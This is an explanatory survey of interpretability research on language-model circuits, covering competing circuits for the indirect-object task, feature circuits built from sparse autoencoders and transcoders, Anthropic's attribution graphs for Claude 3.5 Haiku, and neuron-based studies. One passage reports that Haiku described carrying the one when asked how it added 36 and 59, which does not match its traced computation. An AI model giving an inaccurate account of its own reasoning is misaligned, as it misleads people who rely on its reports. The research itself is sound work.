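In the hand-read circuit, head 10.7 is a *negative* name mover, which lowers the logits of names. This may explain how the three edges solve the task, though the explanation needs testing. With zeros on its query and key inputs, the head can't pick out particular words, so it should attend equally to all of them. The wrong name occurs twice in the prompt and the right name once, so the head would lower the wrong name's logit more. If so, the three edges use a shortcut that exists partly because of the zeros, since the head normally attends to names.

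Removing any one of the three edges from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. This is odd for a single chain, because removing one edge should already break the path. When the researchers banned all three edges from the search, DiscoGP found no sheaf with more than 80% accuracy.

Chen and colleagues succeeded only after they split the task by the order of the names. In one half, the right answer is always the first name ("Jason and Dustin … Dustin gave it to"), and in the other it is always the second. They conclude that no edge is indispensable. However, each half is easier than the original task. A circuit that always picks the first name would get every prompt in the first half right without identifying the repeated name, so the new sheaves may not do the same thing as the old ones.

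### Why there might be many

Chen and colleagues explain their results with a counting argument. They assume that the edges' contributions to the output add together. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there are 20 edges and each adds between −1 and 1 to the logit difference on some prompt. There are 184,756 ways to keep ten of them, and every total lies between −10 and 10. If differences below 0.01 don't matter, there are about 2,000 distinguishable totals, so more than 90 subsets must have the same total. Those subsets all give the same answer as long as the right name has a clear enough lead.

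Every extra prompt weakens the argument, because the subsets have to match on that prompt too. With two prompts there are about 4 million pairs of totals, many more than there are subsets, so counting alone no longer guarantees a match. Real models have far more edges, but datasets also have far more prompts. The main theorem assumes that two matching sets with little overlap exist, so the theory shows how a behaviour could have many circuits but doesn't prove that this happens in GPT-2.

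Most of the experiments used GPT-2 small with zero ablation. A repeat on Pythia-160M also produced sheaves that shared few edges, but their accuracy on the indirect-object task averaged only about 80%. Setting thousands of edges to zero puts a model in a state it never reaches in normal use. A sheaf shows what its edges can do alone, but the intact model may not rely on them in the same way.

The general problem also arises when removed edges are filled with activations from other prompts instead of zeros. ACDC checks the heads in a layer in order of their index numbers, which are arbitrary. When Chen and colleagues shuffled that order and used activations from other prompts, the circuits averaged 353 edges, but only 174 edges appeared in every run.

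### One mechanism, several circuits

Chen and colleagues regard each circuit as one of many valid realisations of the behaviour, and think circuits still have some value despite their results. The best evidence for a version of this view comes from Makou and colleagues, who asked whether circuits that look different also work differently.

Their copying task uses random words, and the model should output D after A B C D … A B C. They ran ACDC separately on rare words, common words and levels in between, three times each, and got 75 circuits from the five models. Circuits for different word frequencies had different edges, but two runs on the same frequency differed almost as much, so the different edges don't show that the model handles rare words in a special way. In the largest model, the average overlap was 38.5% within a frequency and 36.6% between frequencies.

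The differences also had little effect on what the circuits did. Edges found for only one frequency helped almost as much on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, the edges shared by most of the frequency conditions recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Previous-token and induction heads were nearly always in the shared part. To check that their method could detect a real difference, the researchers trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. The method correctly found separate circuits for the two rules.

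This preserves the explanation in terms of the roles that components play. "One head marks the previous word and another searches for the mark" can be true of all 75 circuits. But the edge list is no longer a finding about the model, since another run would have produced a different list. The explanation by roles also holds only if the different circuits share an algorithm. They did in this task and, on less evidence, in a subject–verb agreement task, but the XOR network shows that this isn't guaranteed.

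### Redundancy as the mechanism

Another response is that the model uses several routes at once, so the right explanation includes all of them. The backup heads in the indirect-object circuit were an early hint of this. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which an input X is 0 or 1, two nodes A and B each copy it, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A is perfectly faithful, and so is one with only B. The two are the same size, so preferring the smallest circuit doesn't help choose between them.

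Interchange interventions do distinguish these circuits. If X is 0 but A is forced to 1, the real system outputs 1, while the circuit with only B ignores A and wrongly outputs 0. The circuit with only A fails in the same way when B is forced to 1. Only the circuit with both nodes matches the system every time, so the ambiguity came from running too few tests.

There is some evidence of redundancy in newer models. Yavuz tested three models with 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on questions with an intermediate step, such as one that leads from the Eiffel Tower to France to Paris. For each question, he chose 12 neurons and replaced their activations with those from a question about the first step alone. This usually made the model prefer the intermediate answer, such as "France". He then tested all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons. Among the questions where replacing all 12 changed the preferred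 answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it on their own for 3 of 10 questions in Qwen3, 7 of 10 in Llama-3.2 and 7 of 8 in Gemma-3.

Such pairs were much more common when the model was unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it was confident (4 of 13). He chose the dividing line between unsure and confident after seeing some of the data. The difference may arise simply because the neurons' effects roughly add up, so a small lead takes fewer neurons to overturn and leaves more for a second subset. Finding two ways to *change* an answer is weaker evidence of multiple circuits than finding two routes that each produce it.

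If a behaviour runs through redundant routes, a full explanation of it is no longer small. The 20 indirect-object sheaves together cover 23% of GPT-2 small's edges, far more than anyone could read. Researchers would also need to know which interventions separate the routes, which was obvious with two nodes but is an open problem for large networks.

### Adding criteria

Researchers could instead add requirements until only one candidate is left. Simplicity and other general virtues are the traditional criteria for choosing between competing explanations, but Méloux and colleagues found that preferring the sparsest circuits still left many candidates.

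Requiring a closer match to the model reduces the variety of circuits more. Chen and colleagues ran Edge Pruning repeatedly on the indirect-object task with two different targets. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6.4% when the circuits only had to favour the right name, and by 34% when they had to reproduce the model's probabilities for every possible next word. So part of the variety arises because the usual accuracy score is easy to satisfy. The circuits found with the stricter target were also larger, averaging 499 edges instead of 320, and may include edges unrelated to choosing between the names.

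Other criteria can conflict. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests whether circuits are consistent, meaning the same parts recur across examples of a task, and specific, meaning ablating a circuit harms its own task more than others. It examines two kinds of circuit, both of which had passed tests of necessity. Circuits made of heads and MLP layers were consistent, but ablating them damaged other tasks as much as their own. Ablating circuits made of neurons damaged their own task far more than any other, but few of the neurons recurred across examples.

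Which circuit wins depends on the criteria, so a researcher who chooses them after seeing the candidates can make a favourite win. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts that different purposes call for different explanations, but says researchers should state the behaviour, the allowed kinds of explanation and the measure of error. Once those are fixed, which explanation fits best is a factual question, even if the answer is a tie. Méloux and colleagues note that a tie may not matter to someone who only wants to predict or control a model. Finding out which algorithm the model actually runs requires evidence that rules out the alternatives.

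## Circuits built from learned features, 2024 to 2025

A circuit made of attention heads and MLP layers is hard to explain even when researchers agree on its edges, because an arrow from one MLP layer to another could stand for any of thousands of unrelated things the first layer computes. In 2024, researchers began to build circuits from learned features instead.

Marks and colleagues did this with sparse autoencoders. An autoencoder's features and its error add up to exactly the original activation vector, so substituting the sum for the vector leaves the model's output unchanged. They therefore treated the features and the errors as parts of the model:

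1. Take an autoencoder for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream of every layer.
2. Make each feature a node at each token position, and add a node for each autoencoder's error.
3. Choose a score, such as the log probability of "have" minus that of "has". Estimate how much it would change if a node took its value from a corrupted prompt. The estimate uses averaged gradients, as in EAP-IG, at ten blends of the clean and corrupted activations.
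4. Keep the nodes whose estimated effect passes a threshold, then score and filter the edges between them in the same way.

They tested the method on subject–verb agreement. In Pythia-70M, about 100 nodes accounted for most of the behaviour, while a circuit of neurons needed about 1,500 to account for half. In the larger Gemma-2-2B, the figures were 500 nodes and 50,000 neurons. The comparison makes the features look better than they are, because some of the nodes are error nodes. Each error node is a whole vector that nobody can interpret, and removing the ones in the residual stream severely disrupted the models. The scores also exclude the first third of each circuit, which depends on the particular words in the prompt.

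The researchers had to make a circuit much smaller before they could read it. For sentences like "The girl that the teacher sees has", they set the threshold for including a node so high that the circuit in Pythia-70M had only 86 nodes. Some features detect whether the subject is singular or plural and promote the matching verb. Others detect where the clause about the teacher ends, and the model uses them to carry the subject's number past it. This clearly explains how the parts work together, but the circuit's faithfulness was only 0.21.

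### Taking gender out of a profession classifier

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people could use a feature circuit to fix a model. They trained a classifier on short biographies of male professors and female nurses, so that gender predicted profession perfectly. They tested it on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses, so that gender no longer predicted profession. As expected, the classifier had mostly learned gender.

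Their procedure, SHIFT, first finds the circuit behind the classifier's answers. A person then looks at the text that activates each feature in the circuit and the tokens the feature promotes, and decides whether the feature is relevant to the profession. The person judged 55 of 67 features irrelevant in Pythia-70M and 43 of 46 in Gemma-2-2B. The researchers set those features to zero. As an optional last step, they retrained the classifier's final layer on the same biased biographies.

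The table gives accuracy in percent on the balanced test. "Gender" is how often the answer matched the person's gender instead of their profession, so 50 is ideal. "Worst group" is the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| | Profession: Pythia | Profession: Gemma | Gender: Pythia | Gender: Gemma | Worst group: Pythia | Worst group: Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9 | 67.7 | 87.4 | 81.9 | 24.4 | 18.2 |
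| Random features removed | 61.8 | 67.3 | 87.5 | 82.3 | 24.4 | 18.0 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 76.0 | 54.0 | 51.5 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT and retraining | 93.1 | 95.0 | 52.0 | 52.4 | 89.0 | 92.9 |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0 | 95.0 | 49.4 | 50.6 | 91.9 | 93.1 |

With retraining, SHIFT nearly matched a classifier trained on balanced data, although SHIFT itself used no such data. The researchers abandoned a version that used neurons instead of learned features because almost none of the neurons were interpretable.

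This experiment is some of the best evidence that a feature circuit can be useful. However, the person judged each feature separately and didn't need the edges between them. The result therefore supports the localisation and the descriptions of single features, but it doesn't test an explanation of how the features combine.

The edges may be the least reliable part of these circuits. A later project used the same algorithm on GPT-2 small and tried, but failed, to explain individual predictions completely. For each of five prompts, the researchers looked at the feature that contributed most to the prediction. Only two of the five features clearly matched the model's top next token, including one for closing brackets after "Copyright (C". The features that contributed most to those two had no clear meaning or seemed to concern casual exclamations. Five prompts is a small sample, and one feature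 per step may be too few. The researchers suspected that autoencoders trained on one layer at a time can't be combined to explain a prediction.

### Transcoders

*Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) had already described a problem with edges that pass through an MLP layer. Suppose patching on one prompt shows that a feature for Polish surnames before the layer activates some feature after it. On other prompts, Polish surnames might not activate the later feature, and English surnames might activate it too. This is because the earlier feature acts through many neurons, and each neuron's response depends on everything else in its input.

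Their solution was to replace the layer with something easier to read. A transcoder takes the same input $x$ as the MLP layer and learns to produce the same output, but with many more hidden units, few of which are active at once:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad\qquad \text{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU turns negative numbers into zeros, and each entry of $z$ is the activation of one feature. Training minimises the error in the imitation plus the same kind of activity penalty that autoencoders use:

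$$\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$$

Each transcoder feature $i$ has a vector $e_i$ that it reads with (a row of $W_{\text{enc}}$) and a vector $d_i$ that it writes (a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$). Its direct contribution to a feature $j$ in a later layer, at the same token, is

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. If $d_i \cdot e_j$ is 0.6, feature $i$ contributes 1.2 when its activation is 2 and 0.6 when its activation is 1. The connection $d_i \cdot e_j$ stays the same on every prompt, so researchers can look for it in the weights without running the model.

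Researchers can compare a feature with the starting vector of every token in the same way. For one feature in GPT-2 small, the highest-scoring tokens included "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", so it probably detects Polish and similar surnames. Transcoder features were about as easy to interpret as autoencoder features. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues found a pattern in 41 of 50 transcoder features and 38 of 50 autoencoder features.

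### From a prompt to an attribution graph

In March 2025, Anthropic published two papers that applied transcoders to a commercial language model. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) uses it on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model from October 2024. The method produces an attribution graph, which traces how the features active on one prompt contributed to one output token.

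**Training the transcoder.** They used a cross-layer transcoder, in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer but can write to the output of that MLP layer and every later one. If $a^{k}$ contains the activations of the features that read at layer $k$, the imitation of layer $\ell$'s output is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{k \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to \ell}\,a^{k}$$

The largest cross-layer transcoder for Haiku had 30 million features. Cross-layer transcoders make paths shorter, because a model often carries a concept through many layers and separately trained transcoders need a new feature for it in each one. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders produced a chain of seven Copenhagen features, while the cross-layer transcoder put all of them in layer 1.

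**Building the replacement model.** Next, the researchers substituted the transcoder for all the MLP layers. This replacement model is a rough copy, because errors build up from layer to layer. In an 18-layer research model, the copy's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of test prompts. (The test left out prompts where the original was wrong or was more than 80% confident.)

They then fitted the replacement model to a single prompt. They ran the original model on that prompt and recorded how much each attention head attended to each token. They froze these attention patterns in the replacement model, along with the factors that rescale the residual stream. They also added error nodes, which supply the difference between each MLP layer's real output and the transcoder's approximation of it. The error nodes guarantee that the replacement gives exactly the same output as the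 original on this prompt, so the match isn't evidence that the two models work in the same way.

**Computing the edges.** With the attention patterns and rescaling factors frozen, the only nonlinearity left is the threshold above which a feature becomes active. The direct effect of feature $s$ on feature $t$ is therefore

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s\,w_{s \to t}$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, and $w_{s \to t}$ adds up all the routes from $s$ to $t$ through the residual stream and the frozen heads that don't pass through another feature. The edges into a feature sum to its total input. With invented numbers, if a feature receives 1.2 from one feature, 0.9 from another and −0.3 from an error node, its input is 1.8. This is a big improvement on edges estimated from gradients, since the edges are exact for the replacement model. Whether they are right for the original model is a separate question.

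**Pruning.** Even a short prompt can give millions of edges. To decide which nodes matter, Ameisen and colleagues make all the edge weights positive and scale them so that the edges into each node sum to 1. If $A$ is now the matrix of these scaled weights, the influence of every node on every other, through paths of any length, is

$$B = A + A^2 + A^3 + \dots = (I-A)^{-1} - I$$

Researchers prune the graph by keeping only the nodes and edges with the most influence on the output. This usually removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the share of the behaviour that the graph explains by about 20%. A pruned graph often still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges.

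**Grouping.** A person then reads the features and groups those that play the same role into supernodes. When the 18-layer model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features respond to "Digital" in different contexts and letter cases. On this prompt, only the word's initial D matters, and all three features feed the same later features, so they form one group. The researchers tried clustering features automatically, but no method produced all the groups they needed. Other researchers later automated this step.

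**Testing.** Finally, the researchers change the activations of a group *in the original model* and check whether later groups and the output change as the graph predicts. They usually multiply the activations by a negative number, which is a stronger change than ablation. Lindsey and colleagues chose their labels and groups before running these tests, so they couldn't fit the groups to the results. But they typically tried several ranges of layers and kept the one with the largest effect, which makes it easier for a test to succeed.

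### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas, or it could have learned to associate Dallas with Austin without representing Texas.

In the attribution graph, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the word "Dallas" that activate features for Texas. Features for the word "capital" activate a group labelled "say a capital", which promotes the names of capital cities. The Texas features and the "say a capital" group both activate "say Austin", which raises the logit for "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut around this two-step route.

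They then inhibited the groups one at a time. Inhibiting "Dallas" weakened the Texas and "say Austin" groups but left "say a capital" mostly unchanged, and the model answered with other state capitals. Inhibiting "capital" weakened "say a capital" and "say Austin" but had little effect on the Texas group. When they inhibited "say a capital", the model continued with words that weren't capitals.

For the most convincing test, the researchers first traced the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas" and found a group of California features where the Texas ones had been. They then returned to the Dallas prompt, inhibited the Texas features and activated the California ones, and the model answered "Sacramento". A direct association between Dallas and Austin can't explain this answer, because the prompt still mentioned Dallas.

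The swap shows that later parts of the model can use the state these features represent to produce its capital. It is weaker evidence of how much of the original answer came through these features and how much through the shortcut. Some swaps needed much stronger activations than others, especially when the replacement wasn't a US state. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the features needing stronger activations fit less naturally into the circuit.

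### Rhymes and sums

The language model Haiku seems to plan rhymes before writing a line of verse, rather than looking for one near the end of the line. Lindsey and colleagues gave it the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break before the second line, and they also contributed to the model's choice of the word "like".

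Changing these features affected the last word only when the researchers made the change at the line break. In a random sample of 25 poems, they injected features for "rabbit" or "green" there, and the line ended with the injected word 70% of the time. This is good evidence that the features can control the rhyme. It's less clear how often Haiku plans ahead, because the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The model may not plan in the others, or the transcoder may lack the right features.

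For "36+59=", the graph has two main routes. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other works out the last digit, using a feature that responds when a number ending in 6 is added to one ending in 9. Together they give 95. When Ameisen and colleagues inhibited the features for the final 6, the model gave 98 with high confidence, as if it had kept the rough size but added 9 to 9 in the last column. Inhibiting the features for the final 9 fit this pattern less well, giving 91 when adding 6 to 6 would give 92.

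When Lindsey and colleagues asked Haiku how it had got 95, it described carrying the one, which doesn't match the graph. The researchers had also mistakenly labelled the "6 plus 9" feature as a feature for sums ending in 5, based on example texts alone. They corrected the label by checking the feature on all 10,000 additions of two numbers below 100, but most features have no such complete set of inputs to check.

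### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from those successes. They say that even in these cases, the explanation captures only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms.

Attention is the largest gap. Because the method freezes attention patterns, a graph can show what a head copied but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a prompt that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later ends with "Aunt". The graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction "Sally". It leaves out the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt", which is the central step in an induction head and which researchers had explained by hand in 2021. The multiple-choice question "In what year did World War II end?" is a more serious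 case. The graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model knew that 1945 was correct.

The transcoder also misses part of what the MLP layers compute. Its average reconstruction error was 11.5% for the 18-layer model and 21.7% for Haiku, with about 88 and 235 features active per token. The errors can be concentrated where an explanation is most needed. Haiku refused a malware request written in scrambled capital letters, but nearly all the nodes on the scrambled words were error nodes, so the researchers couldn't trace what had triggered the refusal.

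Inactive features cause a different problem, because a graph of active features leaves them out even when they matter. Haiku has "can't answer" features that make it decline to answer, and features for familiar names suppress them. If a question mentions Michael Jordan, the important fact is that the "can't answer" features are off. The researchers noticed these features by comparing Jordan with an invented person, "Michael Batkin".

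Each graph also holds for only one prompt. The fixed connections between features could in principle give a general account, as Dunefsky and colleagues had hoped, but many of the largest are between features that are never active together, so they don't affect what the model does. Features can also be too narrow. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no feature that was active on all of them. A person can group the different "say during" features into one supernode on each prompt, but that makes it hard to tell whether two prompts use the same mechanism.

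Even a complete graph could describe the wrong process, because the transcoder learns to match the MLP layers' outputs and might compute them differently. Ameisen and colleagues checked this by making the same change in the original model and the replacement model. One layer later, the effects were fairly similar, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8 (1 would mean exactly the same direction). The differences grew substantially over further layers. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, a paper from OpenAI, makes the related criticism that feature circuits are readable because they hide complex computations that researchers only partly understand, so the circuits may partly reflect the researchers' choice of abstraction.

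The tests on Dallas and rhymes are a partial answer to this, since they change the original model's output. They support the broad outline, such as a step from Dallas to Texas, but not each of the thousands of edges in the graph, because the researchers changed whole groups of features and mostly checked whether the effect went in the expected direction.

### Explaining where heads attend

Anthropic soon started work on the gap in attention. A head's attention score for a pair of tokens comes from multiplying the vectors of both tokens by its weights. If each vector is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for every *pair* of features:

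$$\Big(\sum_a u_a\Big)^{\top} W \Big(\sum_b v_b\Big) = \sum_a \sum_b u_a^{\top} W v_b$$

Here the $u_a$ are the features at the token the head attends from, the $v_b$ are those at the token it attends to, and $W$ combines the head's query and key weights. In the Aunt Sally example, a large term might pair an "Aunt" feature at the last word with a "previous word was Aunt" feature at "Sally". The drawback is that 235 active features at each token could produce about 55,000 terms for every head and every pair of tokens.

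*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, July 2025) introduced a method that explains attention patterns through interactions between features and adds these interactions to attribution graphs. Anthropic also tried multitoken transcoders, described in an update on its Transformer Circuits Thread. These imitate an attention layer using features that each have their own attention pattern, made by mixing the original heads' patterns. This could help when several heads perform a function together, though the patterns still come from the original model.

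### An open library and other replications

Outside researchers couldn't check the results on Haiku directly, because Anthropic doesn't release the model's weights. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, released a free library that builds attribution graphs for open models with up to 14 billion parameters. It includes the interface for grouping features and the tools for interventions. People who don't program can use it for two smaller models through the Neuronpedia website. The library needs a transcoder for every MLP layer, and the team trained sets for models in the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. (*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* later avoided this cost by tracing circuits through the MLP neurons themselves.)

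With the library, they repeated the Dallas experiment on Gemma-2 (2 billion parameters) and again found a group of Texas features. The model initially gave "Austin" a probability of 44%. When they multiplied the Texas features by −4 and set the California features to 10 times their normal values, "Sacramento" became the most likely answer at 30%, and "Austin" fell to 9%. This suggests that the two-step route isn't unique to Claude. However, the replication isn't fully independent, because Lindsey and Ameisen were two of the four people who wrote the library. A tenfold activation is also far outside the normal range.

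The interpretability company Goodfire ran a harder test by choosing a task with a known circuit. In that circuit, which other researchers had worked out by hand, neurons suppress years before the starting year and promote later ones. For *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Known Mechanism*, Goodfire researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder with 589,824 features on GPT-2 small and traced the model's computation on the prompt "The war lasted from the year 1711 to 17". The replacement model predicted the same next token as GPT-2 small 59% of the time.

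The graph led Goodfire to relevant features without the careful experiments behind the original circuit, but the features were messier. The one with the most influence on the answer "18" mainly promoted years above 60, whatever the starting year, so it would promote 62 even after 90. Another feature contributed only when the starting year was exactly 11, and a third promoted small numbers, the opposite of what the task requires. Goodfire had selected the features from a single prompt and hadn't grouped them, so combining several prompts might have given a cleaner result.

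EleutherAI wrote its own implementation of the graph-building algorithm, and *Transcoder-based Circuit Analysis for Interpretable Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2025) applied transcoder circuits to models of cell biology. The software makes graphs much easier to produce, but people still have to label and group the features. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues add that nobody yet knows how to combine the graphs from many prompts into one account of how a model performs a task.

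## Neurons, features or weights as the parts of a circuit, 2025 to 2026

The attribution graphs of 2025 were made of learned features, which researchers had to train an extra network to get. Over the next year and a half, several groups questioned whether the extra network is necessary. Some went back to the model's own neurons, while others divided up the weights or trained new models whose weights are easy to follow. The choice matters because an explanation such as "the Texas features activate the 'say Austin' features" assumes that features are the right parts to describe.

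### Learned features and what they miss

The best argument for features comes from tiny networks where the right answer is known. In the toy network that arranges five features as a pentagon, each of the two coordinates is nonzero for at least four of the features, so the network can't be explained one coordinate at a time, but five directions describe it exactly. If language models store concepts this way, neurons are the wrong parts to use, however carefully people describe them. Features had also done better in practice. Marks and colleagues had to give up on neurons when they removed gender from their profession classifier.

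The drawback is that the dictionary doesn't capture everything. Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, estimated that inserting one of the best autoencoders of the time into a model's residual stream made its predictions about as poor as those of a model trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. A feature circuit needs autoencoders at several layers, which may make predictions even worse. The estimate relies on general curves that relate training compute to prediction error, and Neel Nanda replied that it is hard to find the right curve for a particular model. A measurement on GPT-4 gave a similar result, though. With a 16-million-feature autoencoder in a single layer, the model predicted text only as well as it had after 10% of its training.

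An autoencoder could find real concepts and still do this badly because it misses many others. A circuit explanation also needs the missing concepts, which end up in the error nodes.

The features also depend on the size of the dictionary the researcher trains. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 features on the same small model. The number of features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary, mostly because broad features had split into narrower ones. Two researchers could therefore divide the same circuit into different parts just because they chose different dictionary sizes.

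### Circuits made of neurons

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues at Transluce, an AI research laboratory, give a simple reason why neurons had looked so much worse in earlier comparisons. Those comparisons had used the entries of the MLP layer's *output* as "neurons". Those entries have no special status, because rotating the residual stream, along with the matrices that read and write it, would leave the model's computation essentially unchanged. The nonlinear function, however, acts separately on each number inside the layer, which makes the network more likely to align its concepts with those numbers.

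They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B on the subject–verb agreement tasks that Marks and colleagues had used. Circuits made of the inner numbers were about 100 times smaller than those made of output entries, but somewhat larger than those made of autoencoder features.

RelP, a better way of estimating effects, closed the remaining gap in size between neuron circuits and feature circuits. With it, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, making neuron circuits about as small as feature circuits. The nonlinear function in Llama multiplies its input $x$ by a factor $\sigma(x)$ between 0 and 1. At $x = -1.28$, the function outputs −0.28 but its slope is almost exactly 0, so an ordinary gradient gives almost no credit to whatever produced that input. RelP holds the factor fixed at its current value, here 0.22, and credits the input with −1.28 × 0.22 = −0.28. It also holds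 the attention patterns and rescaling factors fixed, as attribution graphs do.

The comparison may even favour features slightly, since their circuits could include error nodes, which neuron circuits don't need. But it covers one grammatical skill, and better autoencoders might have done better. Arora and colleagues' neuron circuits also needed about 100,000 edges to reach a faithfulness above 0.8, far more than anyone could read.

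### Whether the early examples were misread

A circuit of 200 neurons doesn't rule out superposition, because each neuron could hold parts of several concepts. Cammarata, who had helped find the first examples of superposition, argued in October 2026 that he and his colleagues had misinterpreted those examples.

The car detector in InceptionV1 seemed to spread its output over a set of dog neurons in the next layer. If the network had stored the car feature there, some later neuron should read that combination back out, but Cammarata reports that none does. Another famous neuron responded to both cats and cars. According to *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), he now thinks it detects a V shape that cats and cars share.

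He also retrained InceptionV1 with later architectural improvements but the same size and training data. Almost no neurons in the original's last layer were easy to interpret, compared with 99 to 100% in the new version. When he trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes, the smaller ones had neurons for broader concepts, such as one neuron for many kinds of car, while larger ones had a neuron for each kind. This counters the argument that a network with more concepts than neurons must represent unrelated concepts in the same neurons, because it could merge related ones instead.

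For language models, the evidence is more preliminary. Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations as separate "poles". He estimates that about 90% of poles in Qwen3-32B have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. He thinks many neurons that seem to do several things started with one and expanded from it. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

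The 90% is hard to interpret because someone else could reasonably count two jobs in that example. Cammarata acknowledges that the figure depends on what counts as a single thing and how many weak activations are included. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models. Both Hilton and Cammarata could be right, since researchers could know what most neurons respond to and still know very little about how they produce a particular answer.

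Neurons can also be the wrong parts of a circuit when there is no superposition. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists other ways for a neuron to respond to unrelated things. Suppose two features lie at right angles in a space of two neurons, each halfway between the neurons' axes. Each neuron responds to both features, even though the space has room for both and nothing is in superposition. Whether neurons are the right parts therefore has to be tested directly.

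### Defining a neuron's role by its circuits

Cammarata and four colleagues at Goodfire published such tests in November. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each of its MLP layers is divided into many small MLPs, called experts. A router chooses a few of them for each token, and one shared expert always runs.

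Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the chosen experts on every token raised the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, by only 2.9%. Most of a neuron's influence came from its highest and lowest 3% of activations, so the explanations focused on those.

They define a neuron's role by what it does in circuits, and treat the topics of the texts that activate it as secondary:

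1. Take an occasion on which the neuron fires.
2. Trace back to the earlier neurons that drove it, and forward to the later neurons that used its output. Together these form the neuron's subcircuit on that occasion.
3. Repeat this for other texts and group similar subcircuits into clusters, called modes.
4. Treat each mode as one computational function.

Most neurons had either a single mode or one mode that accounted for nearly all of their causal effect. A neuron for Colorado, for example, also had a rare mode for tornadoes.

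Looking at what a neuron contributes, and not only at the texts that activate it, can change how researchers interpret it. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that contributes the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Someone who read only the texts would see two unrelated topics. An existing automatic description of when the neuron fires doesn't mention John.

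The definition is weak in that it traces connections from neuron to neuron. If fifty neurons jointly carried one concept, an explanation based on it could list fifty similar roles without showing that the group is the real unit.

AI agents then ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions of them. A judge model used the descriptions to predict, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a passage. But the comparison passages were random text, which rarely resembles the text that makes a neuron fire. Huang and colleagues had identified the same weakness in the 2023 scores.

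A harder test of a neuron's description is whether it can be used to simulate the neuron's activations. Tigges and colleagues ablated a neuron and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from its description. This repaired 73% of the damage to the model's predictions that such a replacement could repair. Using the descriptions, a model also wrote text that activated the neurons more strongly than anything in a sample of 10 billion tokens.

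### Replies to the neuron studies

The sparsity result came from one model. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, repeated the measurement on 23 open models, asking how many neurons each had to keep per token if the loss could rise by at most 2.9%. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number it needed still rose twentyfold. The same happened in every family of ordinary models, meaning those without experts:

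| Family | Model sizes (parameters) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5× |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1× |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3× |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4× |

The number of components matters more than their share of the model to someone who has to read the explanation. A circuit for one behaviour can be much smaller than these totals, like the 200 neurons for verb agreement, because it doesn't have to preserve the model's other predictions. Still, the trend suggests that complete explanations get longer as models grow.

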